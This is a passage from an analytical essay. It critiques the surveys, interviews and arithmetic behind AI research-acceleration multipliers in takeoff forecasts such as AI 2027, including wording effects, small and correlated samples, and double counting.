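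Field and colleagues conducted newer interviews on the subject, but they concentrated on risks and how to reduce them and did not repeat Owen's exercise. Of the 182 researchers they invited, 25 took part, including 11 current or former employees of frontier companies and 9 academics. Seventeen of the 25 expected AI to move from helping with code to doing research with growing independence. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages, in which AI first speeds up individual researchers, then handles parts of projects under human direction, and finally runs complete research cycles.

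One participant from a frontier company gave numbers for the first two stages, imagining a tool that would "add 5x" to their coding speed and later one that worked at "three to five times my speed". These figures are similar to those from METR's game, but they come from one person describing tools for their own work. Four participants described the path in time horizons, from software tasks of an hour or two to research projects of more than 40 hours. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies, so answers from either group may not represent the whole field.

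### The chance of a threefold acceleration

Owen's interviewees described effects on their own work. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, about the pace of AI progress as a whole. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) how likely it was that progress would accelerate more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027.

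METR and the institute defined the acceleration in terms of *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model used twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown by a factor of 4. More precisely, this growth is the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the new model with the old algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Since no single benchmark can compare very different models, the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts to judge when two models are equally valuable.

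The forecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. This would fit six years of progress into two, so the yearly growth factor would have to be cubed. For example, growth of 10 times a year would become 1,000 times a year.

This threshold is higher than a software multiplier of 3. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate and accounts for half of ordinary progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, the software multiplier would have to be 5 to reach it.

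Experts gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Neither group expected growth in physical computing power to speed up much. Both thought a rapid acceleration would most likely come from better post-training, the methods developers use to improve a model after its main training run.

The forecasters then gave new probabilities assuming that AI had reached some milestone. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the median forecast was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. METR concluded that seeing AI reach this level would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups about acceleration.

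Nearly all of that convergence came from the superforecasters. A forecaster who held both of their medians, 8% overall and 18% if AI reaches the milestone, could give AI at most a 44% chance of reaching it ($0.08/0.18$), because otherwise the overall probability would be above 8%. The superforecasters may therefore have doubted that AI would get that far in time. The experts' median hardly moved, as if they considered the milestone almost uninformative. But a group's medians need not be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities must be, and in groups of 8 and 10 a few answers can shift them noticeably. METR calls some of its averages fragile because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

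Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks that take about a day. Many already expected this to happen by 2027. One participant suspected developers would end up training their models for the test. Another thought RE-Bench left out the novelty and open-ended planning that matter most for acceleration, and cited Owen's interviews as evidence.

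These answers are compatible with what Owen's interviewees said a year earlier about easier tasks, although they may look less optimistic. Even a gain of 2.5 times for each researcher falls short of the threshold, so six of Owen's eight researchers could have been right about their own work without expecting anything close to a threefold acceleration overall.

The surveyed experts and superforecasters disagreed most about acceleration when the milestone was a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The surveyed experts generally thought such an acceleration would imply artificial general intelligence, but the superforecasters were split. METR saw signs in the written explanations that some participants had understood the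 definitions differently, so part of the disagreement may be about what the question meant.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about consequences. The pilot also included four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most of the damage.

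The deadline makes the headline probabilities hard to use in a takeoff model, because a forecaster could expect automated research to triple the pace of progress eventually and still give a low probability. Suppose that AI matched human researchers only at the end of 2027. The latest two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028, so if progress in 2027 went at the ordinary pace, 2028 would have to bring five years of progress. That would need a software multiplier of 9, on the same assumptions as before.

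A conditional forecast also differs from an estimate of cause and effect. If AI beats researchers on month-long projects by 2027, progress has probably been fast already, perhaps for reasons that would continue without automated research. The forecast includes progress from those other causes, which a progress multiplier should leave out. A better question for estimating the multiplier would be how much progress the company would make in two years with a specified AI available from the start, and how much it would make without that AI.

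### A tenfold acceleration of technology

A larger group answered a similar question in 2023. The survey of 2,778 AI researchers that included the question about halving past inputs also asked some of them how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years.

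| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of 299 respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

A slight majority, 53%, thought the chance was at least about even. Using the middle of each range gives an average probability of about 44%. That is well above the pilot's headline figures, even though the acceleration is more than three times as large. But the AI in this question is much more capable, doing nearly all research and development in every field, and it doesn't have to exist by any particular date. The pilot's experts also gave probabilities above 50% when they could assume that AI was able to replace human researchers.

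AI Impacts gave a different group of 298 respondents a version of the question that assumed AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents estimated the chance that global technological improvement would then increase dramatically, for instance by a factor of ten. The median estimate was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The two-year answer is more relevant to a takeoff model, because thirty years is enough time to build factories, robots and laboratories.

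Even that answer concerns technology in general. A researcher who expects AI software to improve ten times faster, but aircraft and medicines only slightly faster, would have to give a low probability. The survey's answers on other subjects also changed a great deal when the wording changed slightly.

Grace and colleagues report that the medians for both of these questions were the same in 2022 and 2023 as in 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Researchers changed their minds much more about when such AI would arrive than about how quickly technology would advance afterwards.

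### How such forecasts have fared

Conditional forecasts can't be scored until the condition comes true, but related forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only 5 of the set's 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved 3 between them. Still, the institute's earlier work also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

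By contrast, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people. In a trial of laboratory skills described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecast for the improvement from language models in mid-2025 was 27%, but the actual figure was 5%. Superforecasters came closer than experts in biosecurity or virology. Software developers in METR's early-2025 trial also expected AI to save them time, and still believed afterwards that it had, although it had slowed them down.

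If forecasts about automated research go wrong in the same way, AI will reach the milestones sooner than forecasters expect but speed up research less than they expect once it gets there. The second error matters more for a progress multiplier. But both trials tested AI tools from 2025, so they are weaker evidence about how well people judge the benefit of newer models.

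## How wording, inexperience and sampling affect the answers

Experts' forecasts about AI have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low, and the way to fix these errors depends on what caused them. A forecaster can rewrite a confusing question, but better wording won't give researchers experience they lack. Even a clear question may get skewed answers if the forecaster asks only a few like-minded friends.

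### One question, several answers

In AI Impacts' large 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents one of two versions of the same question. Half estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability that AI would reach the milestone by three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. Fixed dates also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

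A second comparison gave an even larger gap. The combined forecast of 1,714 people gave a 50% chance that AI could do every *task* by 2047. For the 774 people asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. The occupation group had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job that they expected AI to take over especially late. To be consistent, they had to put "all occupations" later still. Only the task group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

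Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest edition, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The analysis included 1,580 respondents. The date for all tasks had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098, still a gap of 56 years. Surveying more people makes the average answer to each question more precise, but it doesn't remove the gap between the answers to two different questions.

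The effect can be far larger when people have little idea of the answer. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a forum post, gives the medians as 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and listed examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' technical training may protect them from swings of this size.

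The surveys about automated laboratories have been too small for such experiments, but their wording could affect the answers in similar ways. The Twitter poll on having ten times the compute offered three bands, with 1.2 to 2 times the usual pace in the middle. Someone with no firm opinion could easily assume the middle band is the normal answer. If the middle band had been 2 to 5, more people might have chosen a figure above 2.

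Forethought's interviewers hinted at both lower and higher estimates. They introduced the scenario by saying they were "really curious about the bottlenecks that might still arise", and the script had them ask about "any other bottlenecks" after both the project question and the overall pace question. Each reminder gives the researcher another reason to lower their estimate. But the script also stressed, in capitals, how abundant the labour would be, and had the interviewers ask how that labour could get around each bottleneck.

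The forecaster can also misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report on its expert panel after titotal's blog post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* described a problem with one of the questions. The question had asked people to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress, not how likely that progress was.

The best way to deal with wording effects is to give random halves of the sample different wordings and publish both results. A forecaster with only five respondents can instead ask each of them the question in two ways. For example, if a respondent says that three years of progress would take one year, the forecaster can later ask how much progress the company would make in its first six months. If the answers conflict, the respondent can explain which one they believe.

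### When the parts come to more than the whole

Splitting a question into parts can raise the answer. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. Each description has a certain amount of support, $s$, in a person's mind. The probability they give to $A$ rather than its alternative $B$ is

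$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

If the forecaster "unpacks" $A$ into the separate parts $A_1$ and $A_2$, people think of possibilities that the short description didn't bring to mind, so that

$$s(A) \leq s(A_1) + s(A_2).$$

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The actual figure was over 90%, so the higher total was more accurate.

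The Forethought interviews seem to show the same effect. The researchers' four separate speedups multiply to about 14 on average, while their direct answers average 5. This is only an analogy, because support theory is about probabilities that add up, but exaggeration builds up faster when the parts multiply. If each of the four answers is 30% too high, the product is too high by a factor of $1.3^4 \approx 2.9$, which is enough to turn 5 into 14.

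Overlap between the items could also produce the gap without any exaggeration. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of experiments. Removing bugs would save 50 of those hours, and so would better design, so either change alone gives a speedup of 2. If the two savings are independent, both changes together leave 25 hours, a speedup of 4. If they would save the same 50 hours, the speedup is still 2. Some overlap is likely, since some of the researchers counted a misguided experiment as a kind of bug, and better design would also prevent it.

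The items also differ from the direct question because most cover only a project's experiments, not overall progress. Even perfectly accurate answers to the items could therefore multiply to more than the direct estimate.

Before choosing between these explanations, it helps to check whose answers create the gap.

| Researcher | Separate speedups multiplied | Direct answer for overall progress |
|---|---|---|
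| 1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 2 | About 9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 400 to 20,000 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 to 25, without smaller experiments | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Researcher 2 mostly compared the items with each other, so the table's speedup of about 1.7 for each is an assumption. Researcher 4 said only that smaller experiments would speed things up massively. If we take the middle of each range and leave out that unquantified gain, the geometric mean of the products is about 15, close to the published 14. Without Researcher 3 it falls to 4.0, while the direct answers average 3.6, so most of the gap between the products and the direct answers comes from Researcher 3. Some of the gap may remain, because a figure of 10 for Researcher 4's missing answer would raise the 4.0 to about 7. But these interviews are weak evidence that researchers in general give higher answers when a forecaster splits up the question.

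Unpacking a question can lower the estimated speedup if it makes respondents think of obstacles and delays rather than gains. The occupation question in the AI Impacts survey arguably did this by having people picture the jobs that would be hardest for AI to do. Forethought's script put its list of gains after the question about overall pace, unless the researcher had already brought up compute, and had no instruction for interviewers to ask for a new overall estimate afterwards.

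A better script would list gains and obstacles in equal detail. It would make each item conditional on the one before, for example by asking how much improved design would help *if there were already no bugs*. The interviewer would then show the researcher both totals and ask which they trust and why.

### What researchers have had a chance to learn

Wording matters less when people know the answer. A researcher asked how long last week's training run took will give much the same answer however the interviewer words the question. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the good instincts of firefighters, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for the cues an expert notices to predict what will happen, and the expert needs plenty of practice with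 prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks mostly can't, because the cues they use predict very little. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor sign of whether the conditions hold.

Some parts of the automated-laboratory scenario come close to meeting these conditions. Researchers write code every day and quickly find out whether it runs. They also know from the logs how long experiments take. Their estimates of how often a bug ruins a run, or how long a team waits for chips, should be fairly good.

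Judging the value of better experiments is harder. Results can take weeks, and a researcher who rejects an idea rarely finds out what it would have shown. She can judge her colleagues' research taste by their results, but results also depend on luck and how many chips the company gave each colleague.

No researcher has experienced a 900-fold increase in labour, which is nearly ten doublings. Someone at one of the fastest-growing companies might have seen staff grow ninefold in two years, but that is only a little over three doublings, and the company added chips as well.

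Kahneman and Klein say that professionals have *fractionated expertise* when they are skilled at some parts of their work but not others, and they may not notice when they move from one to the other. Forethought's interviews move within a few minutes from a project the researcher knows in detail to thirty years of progress at an imaginary company. Researchers may remain just as confident when answering about the company, where they have less expertise.

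Many respondents also have little practice thinking about the subject. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 7.6% had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues warn that experts in a subject have often forecast poorly, and that there is no established way to make these judgements well.

Inexperience could push the answers in either direction. A researcher might picture only a few more good colleagues and underestimate the speedup. Or she might overestimate it because she overlooks delays that she would notice if she had to manage such a company, as the players did in METR's simulation.

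One remedy is to ask researchers only about changes they have experienced, such as a doubling of their team, and have the forecaster extrapolate from their answers. Those answers are more trustworthy, but most of the final number then comes from the extrapolation. The same was true of the compute polls, where gains and losses gave different elasticities. However, critics can see the extrapolation and replace it.

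AI companies could also give their staff practice at making these predictions. Before starting a project, a team could predict how much sooner it would finish with ten times as many AI agents and no extra chips. The company could then run matched projects with and without the extra agents and tell everyone the results. After a few dozen predictions, researchers would have learned something about tenfold changes, although a 900-fold change would still be far outside their experience.

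### Numbers too large to picture

People often respond too little to very large differences in quantity. In an early 1990s study led by the economist William Desvousges, people said how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was about \$80 among those told this would save 2,000 birds, \$78 for 20,000 and \$88 for 200,000. One explanation is that people pictured a single bird covered in oil and answered based on how strongly they felt about that image.

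Researchers who imagine an automated company may similarly picture a busy office full of fast workers, whether the interviewer tells them that labour has increased 100-fold or 10,000-fold. Forethought's interviewers gave everyone the same 900-fold increase, so their data can't show whether the number affected the answers.

But the bird study applies only partly here. Anyone who cares about birds should value 200,000 of them far more than 2,000, so nearly equal answers look like a mistake. Similar answers about research speed could be right, because a shortage of compute may mean that the last 9,000 workers add almost nothing. Estimating the pace of research is also a different task from deciding how much to give to a cause.

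A forecaster could test for this by giving different groups different amounts of labour. Suppose that progress rises with a constant elasticity. A speedup of 5 from 900 times the labour then implies an elasticity of

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 900} \approx 0.24,$$

so the answer should be about 3 for a 100-fold increase and about 9 for a 10,000-fold one. If every group says 5, respondents either expect a ceiling or haven't taken in the number. Their explanations should help to tell these apart, since someone who expects a ceiling can usually say what causes it.

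Economists have also found that people exaggerate when nothing depends on their answers. Researchers who study this *hypothetical bias* compare what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the money is real. A review by John List and Craig Gallet (2001) found that hypothetical amounts were on average about three times the real ones. A later review by James Murphy and colleagues (2005) found a median ratio of only 1.35, with a few very high ratios pulling up the average.

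Dividing the speedup of 5 by one of these ratios would be a mistake. People overstate what they would pay partly because a high figure sounds generous and they don't have to hand over the money. A researcher guessing at the pace of an imaginary company has no such reason to go high, and may want to sound sober instead. In both situations, a careless answer has no consequences for the person giving it. Trials that compare developers' estimates with measured working times are much closer to the researcher's situation. A forecaster could also give respondents a reason to think carefully by adding questions that will soon have answers, such as how long current projects will take, and paying for accuracy.

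### Who gets asked

Many of the people who supplied the figures used in takeoff models were friends or professional contacts of the person asking. Forethought interviewed only five people, and the survey on better colleagues had only eight respondents.

With samples this small, chance can shift the average a lot. If Forethought's five researchers were a random sample, and answers followed a bell curve on a log scale, a 95% confidence interval for the average speedup would run from about 1.8x to 14.4x. With 20 people who disagreed to the same extent, it would narrow to about 3.4x to 7.5x.

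Even the wider interval is too narrow for people who know each other. Friends read the same forecasts and discuss them together, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of $r$, then $n$ people are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five people are worth about 1.7. Adding more friends hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 2. One of Forethought's interviewees was glad to hear that others also considered compute a bottleneck, so the interviewers must have told that person something about earlier answers. If they did so before asking for the numbers, the answers weren't fully independent.

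People who expect fast AI progress are probably also over-represented. They are more likely to be friends with takeoff forecasters, to work at a frontier AI company, and to spend an hour on a thought experiment about 900 times the labour. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts collected by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It also reports that the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do. If the same pattern holds for speedups, forecasters closer to those companies will give higher estimates. People near the frontier may be overconfident, but they may also know about results that others haven't seen.

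Employees of AI companies also have a personal stake in the answer. Many own shares that would rise in value if investors expected automated research to succeed, and believing that one's work is about to change the world is pleasant. But people can also have reasons to hope for a low number. The interviewee who was glad about the compute bottleneck said that "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying", meaning runaway progress from better software alone. Someone who feels that way might accept a bottleneck too readily.

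Large surveys avoid some of these problems. AI Impacts invites everyone who published at certain venues, pays them, and gives few clues about the content before they agree to take part. In 2023, 15% took the survey, and in 2024 about 10% did. These rates are normal for surveys of this size. Grace, in *FAQ*, cites another survey of AI researchers with 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%. Low response rates bias the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. According to AI Impacts, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as the average author to take part, but seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought very bad outcomes were.

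The same method misses many of the people a takeoff forecaster most wants to reach. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented in the latest edition, because those companies publish less than they used to. A forecaster has to choose between a few insiders, who mostly know each other, and thousands of outsiders, most of whom have never worked with as many chips as a frontier company has.

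A company could avoid this choice by drawing names at random from its own research staff and letting an outside group run the survey anonymously. The invitation shouldn't mention takeoff. Respondents should also say how soon they expect AI to automate research, so that the forecaster can check whether those who expect it early also estimate larger speedups. If they do, the forecaster can show how the average would change with a different mix of respondents.

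### Why the answers may still be worth having

The alternative to a poor survey is usually the modeller's own guess, which comes from one person who has never run an automated company either and may have less experience of frontier research than the respondents. Modellers also have a stake in the answer, because a dramatic forecast attracts attention. When Kokotajlo and Lifland asked their friends about better colleagues, the median answer was well above the pair's own guess, which gave them a reason to reconsider. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers aren't accurate forecasters, but defend their survey because they think few people are better placed to guess and averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate.

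Some of the errors lower the estimated speedup. Questions about bottlenecks probably do, and the difficulty of picturing 900 times the labour may too. Respondents in the AI Impacts surveys have also brought forward their date for AI that outperforms people at every task, from 2061 in the 2016 edition to 2042 in the latest. If researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve, they may also underestimate how useful it will be in their own work, although the trials and forecasts so far suggest that people overestimate its usefulness.

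Even the record on speed is mixed. In 2016, AI Impacts asked when AI would manage 18 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. For 15 of them, respondents in the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 group had. A forecaster who raises every answer because AI has surprised people, or lowers it because respondents are enthusiasts, assumes that one of these errors outweighs all the others. The evidence better supports widening the range around the average than moving the average.

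## Combining answers into a multiplier: the AI 2027 calculation

When a forecaster multiplies several uncertain answers together, the result has a wider range than any single answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland had to multiply answers this way in April 2025 to estimate the progress multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher. They settled on 25, and their later multipliers build on that number.

AI 2027 describes a hypothetical company with computing power equal to about 10 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The company uses 5% of this to run AI workers. AI 2027 estimates that this is enough to run 200,000 copies of a model, which together match 50,000 workers who each finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. It estimates the multiplier for this company in three ways.

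| Method | Multiplier | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factor list: guess each source of extra speed and multiply | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Staged scenario: make the staff faster, then more numerous, then better | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Interviews: adjust the answers from Forethought's five researchers | 24 | 5 to 112 |

AI 2027 set the factor list aside and chose 25 because the other two results nearly agreed. The factor list is still worth examining because AI 2027 used the same approach for the superhuman coder and kept that result.

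### The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5

No survey asked about a superhuman coder, so Kokotajlo and Lifland worked out its multiplier from their own guesses. If coding 100 times faster only saved time, coding would have to take up about 81% of the research cycle for Amdahl's law to give a multiplier of 5. If coding takes up less, the rest of the gain has to come from using the chips better.

The largest gain on their list comes from concentrating chips on the best project. In their example, a team with 20% of the company's chips would work only about 1.5 times faster if it got all of them today, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could work about 5 times faster. They guess that this flexibility would make the whole company 1.5 to 3 times faster.

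They add a factor of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments where possible, and another 1.2 to 2 for wasting less compute, since the AI could check every experiment for bugs and stop it once the result was clear. More elaborate experiments, which test several things at once, add 1.1 to 1.5. Finally, copies of one model share blind spots, which they count as a factor of 0.8 to 1. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

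$$2.12 \times 1.55 \times 1.55 \times 1.28 \times 0.89 \approx 5.8.$$

This matches their own result of 5.8, which has a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. They lowered it to 5 after considering some factors the calculation leaves out. The coder would also help a little with choosing experiments, which would raise the number, but thinking and planning time might become a bottleneck sooner than they expect, which would lower it.

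The factor for concentrating chips is the easiest to check. If the best project uses 20% of the company's chips and produces a share $s$ of its progress, giving that project all the chips multiplies the company's progress by at most $5s$. A factor of 2.12 therefore requires the best project to produce at least 42% of the company's progress already. That could be true if a few ideas matter far more than the rest, but it isn't obviously true of a large company with dozens of teams.

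### Why the factor list came out at 417

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed further gains on top of the coder's 5.

| Further gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the best project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Debugging experiment designs and stopping early | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running more experiments at small scale | 1.5 to 3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better research taste from more thinking | 2 to 8 |
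| Better research taste from more skill | 1.5 to 5 |
| Shared blind spots | 0.3 to 1 |

The middles of these ranges multiply to about 74. Multiplying that by 5 gives 370, and multiplying it by the unrounded 5.8 gives 430, so the published 417 is about right as arithmetic. AI 2027 rejected that figure because it "feels too high".

A better reason to reject it is that several gains appear at both milestones, so the list probably counts some of them twice. Concentrating chips contributes a factor of 2.12 for the coder and another 2.12 for the researcher, which multiply to 4.5. To gain that much in the example where the best project has 20% of the chips, that project would already have to produce 90% of the company's progress. A superhuman AI researcher might think of a better project, but the list already includes that gain under research taste.

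If this method exaggerates, the coder's multiplier is probably too high as well. Reducing 417 to 25 is equivalent to raising it to the power of 0.53, and the same correction would reduce the coder's 5.8 to about 2.5. That correction may be too large, because the coder's list is shorter and offers fewer chances to count something twice. But reducing 5.8 to 5 is a very small adjustment, given that the method's inventors judged its other result to be too high by a factor of 17.

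### The staged scenario

The staged scenario begins with the company's existing staff and changes one thing at a time:

$$\underbrace{7}_{\text{speed}} \times \underbrace{3}_{\text{numbers}} \times \underbrace{2.5}_{\text{quality}} \times \underbrace{0.49}_{\text{diversity}} \approx 26.$$

**Speed.** In this stage, everyone becomes 30 times faster while the chips stay the same. The estimate of 7 comes from the compute polls, adjusted for frontier researchers. Correct arithmetic gives nearly 8, which would raise the final multiplier to 28. Lifland's preferred figure of 10 would give 37, and the 14 implied by the unadjusted Slack poll would give 52. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a range for each later stage but not for this one, although one adjustment to a six-person poll halves the answer.

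The company then gets 30 times as many of these fast workers. Chips are already scarce, so Kokotajlo and Lifland brainstormed what the extra workers could usefully do. The workers could monitor experiments and debate when to stop them, or put 30 times as much thought into each design. They could also pursue work that needs few chips, such as theory or studying how models work internally. The estimated multiplier from the extra workers is 3, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.

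One way to check the factor of 3 is to compare extra workers with extra speed. This stage would bring another factor of nearly 8 if 30 workers were as useful as one worker who is 30 times faster, and a factor of 1 if they were useless. The geometric mean of those two factors is 2.8. So 3 is a sensible guess for someone who has no idea where in that range the true factor is, but it adds no evidence about research.

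**Quality.** Everyone becomes as good as the company's best researcher, which gives a factor of 2.5. That number comes from halving, in ratio terms, the answer given by eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

**Diversity.** The workers are now mostly copies of each other, so they may all miss the same things. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" at a factor between about 0.25 and 0.95. They give the lower end as 0.25 in one place and 0.28 in another, but the result is 26 or 27 either way. More importantly, the factor halves the multiplier and isn't based on any survey.

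### The interviews

The third method starts from the average speedup of 5 in Forethought's interviews, where each employee had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland double it to convert overall progress into software progress, then apply the same factor of 2.5 for quality:

$$5 \times 2 \times 2.5 = 25.$$

Their simulation of the uncertainty gives 24. They model the 5 as a bell curve on a log scale, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 20. That range is reasonable for five answers that ran from about 1.5 to 20, and it explains why the final interval is so wide.

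The doubling is an approximation. The additive formula given earlier converts an overall speedup of 5 into a software speedup of 9 rather than 10, which lowers the result to 22.5. Leaving out the researcher who expected a speedup of 20 lowers it to 18. The result doesn't need to be raised to account for AI workers never sleeping, because the interviewers had told the researchers to include that in their estimates.

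### How much the agreement is worth

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the staged scenario and the interviews led to nearly the same number. The match is weaker evidence for a multiplier of around 25 than it would be if the two methods were independent, because both use the same factor for quality. They would agree about equally well if that factor were quite different.

| Assumption | Staged scenario | Interviews |
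|---|---|---|
| Central values, as used | 26 | 25 |
| Quality factor of 1.6 instead of 2.5 | 16 | 16 |
| Quality factor of 4 instead of 2.5 | 41 | 40 |
| Diversity penalty in both methods | 26 | 12 |
| Diversity penalty in neither method | 52 | 25 |

The last two rows show a more serious problem. Before adjustments for quality or diversity, both methods estimate the software multiplier for the same company, one with 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast. The staged scenario gives 21, and the interviews give 10. The results match only because the staged scenario then roughly halves its multiplier to account for lost diversity, while the interview method makes no such adjustment.

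It is hard to justify treating the two scenarios differently. Forethought's interviewees imagined copies of every employee, who would be as varied as the existing staff. Replacing them all with copies of one excellent model loses that variety, as it does in the staged scenario. One could argue for dropping the penalty, since the definition of a superhuman AI researcher requires enough breadth to match top researchers with complementary skills, but the staged scenario would then give 52.

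The two methods give 12 and 26 if both include the penalty, or 25 and 52 if neither does. The geometric mean of the lowest and highest results is still about 25. So 25 is a fair central estimate from these inputs, but it has much less support than two matching results would suggest. A forecaster could accept all the survey answers and still prefer 12 or 50.

### Extending the multiplier to 250

The next milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by another 10 for its better research taste, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

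They get the 10 by squaring the survey's 3.25 for taste, rather than the 6.25 for all skills together, because they expect engineering to be a minor constraint by then. Squaring 6.25 would have given a multiplier of nearly 1,000. In an April 2025 discussion of the forecast, Greenblatt guessed that the median employee of an AI company is about 10 times worse at using compute than the best one. Squaring that gap would give a factor of 100 and a multiplier of 2,500. If the gap in taste were only a factor of 2, the multiplier would be 100.

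All of these figures assume that taste can keep improving well beyond the best human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this by pointing out that returns to taste don't seem to flatten near the top of the human range. They also appeal to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, if the best researchers are far ahead of ordinary ones, the limit is probably a similar distance ahead of the best. A much larger human population would probably contain someone with better taste than anyone alive, and human minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds.

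This is a decent argument that the best living researcher isn't at the limit. It gives little evidence of how far away the limit is, or whether AI could approach it with a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their use of Lindy's law highly speculative. They compare themselves to a caveman who walks into the sea, finds that it soon gets too deep to stand, and tries to guess its depth miles from shore. For the last milestone, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task, they extend the same pattern once more and reduce the result to allow for diminishing returns, which gives a multiplier of 2,000.

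### From multipliers to dates

To turn these numbers into dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each step would take humans working without AI, then let AI speed up the work. In their simulation, the multiplier rises exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If a step needs $H$ human-only years and the multiplier climbs from $A$ to $B$ in proportion to the progress made, the step takes

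$$T = \int_0^1 \frac{H}{A\,(B/A)^x}\,dx = \frac{H}{\ln (B/A)}\left(\frac{1}{A} - \frac{1}{B}\right)$$

calendar years, where $x$ is the fraction of the step completed. For four human-only years and a multiplier that climbs from 5 to 25, this gives

$$T = \frac{4}{\ln 5}\left(\frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{25}\right) \approx 0.40,$$

or nearly five months. Their published median is 0.3 years, mainly because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. For the other two steps, the formula reproduces their published medians.

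| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years | With multipliers halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
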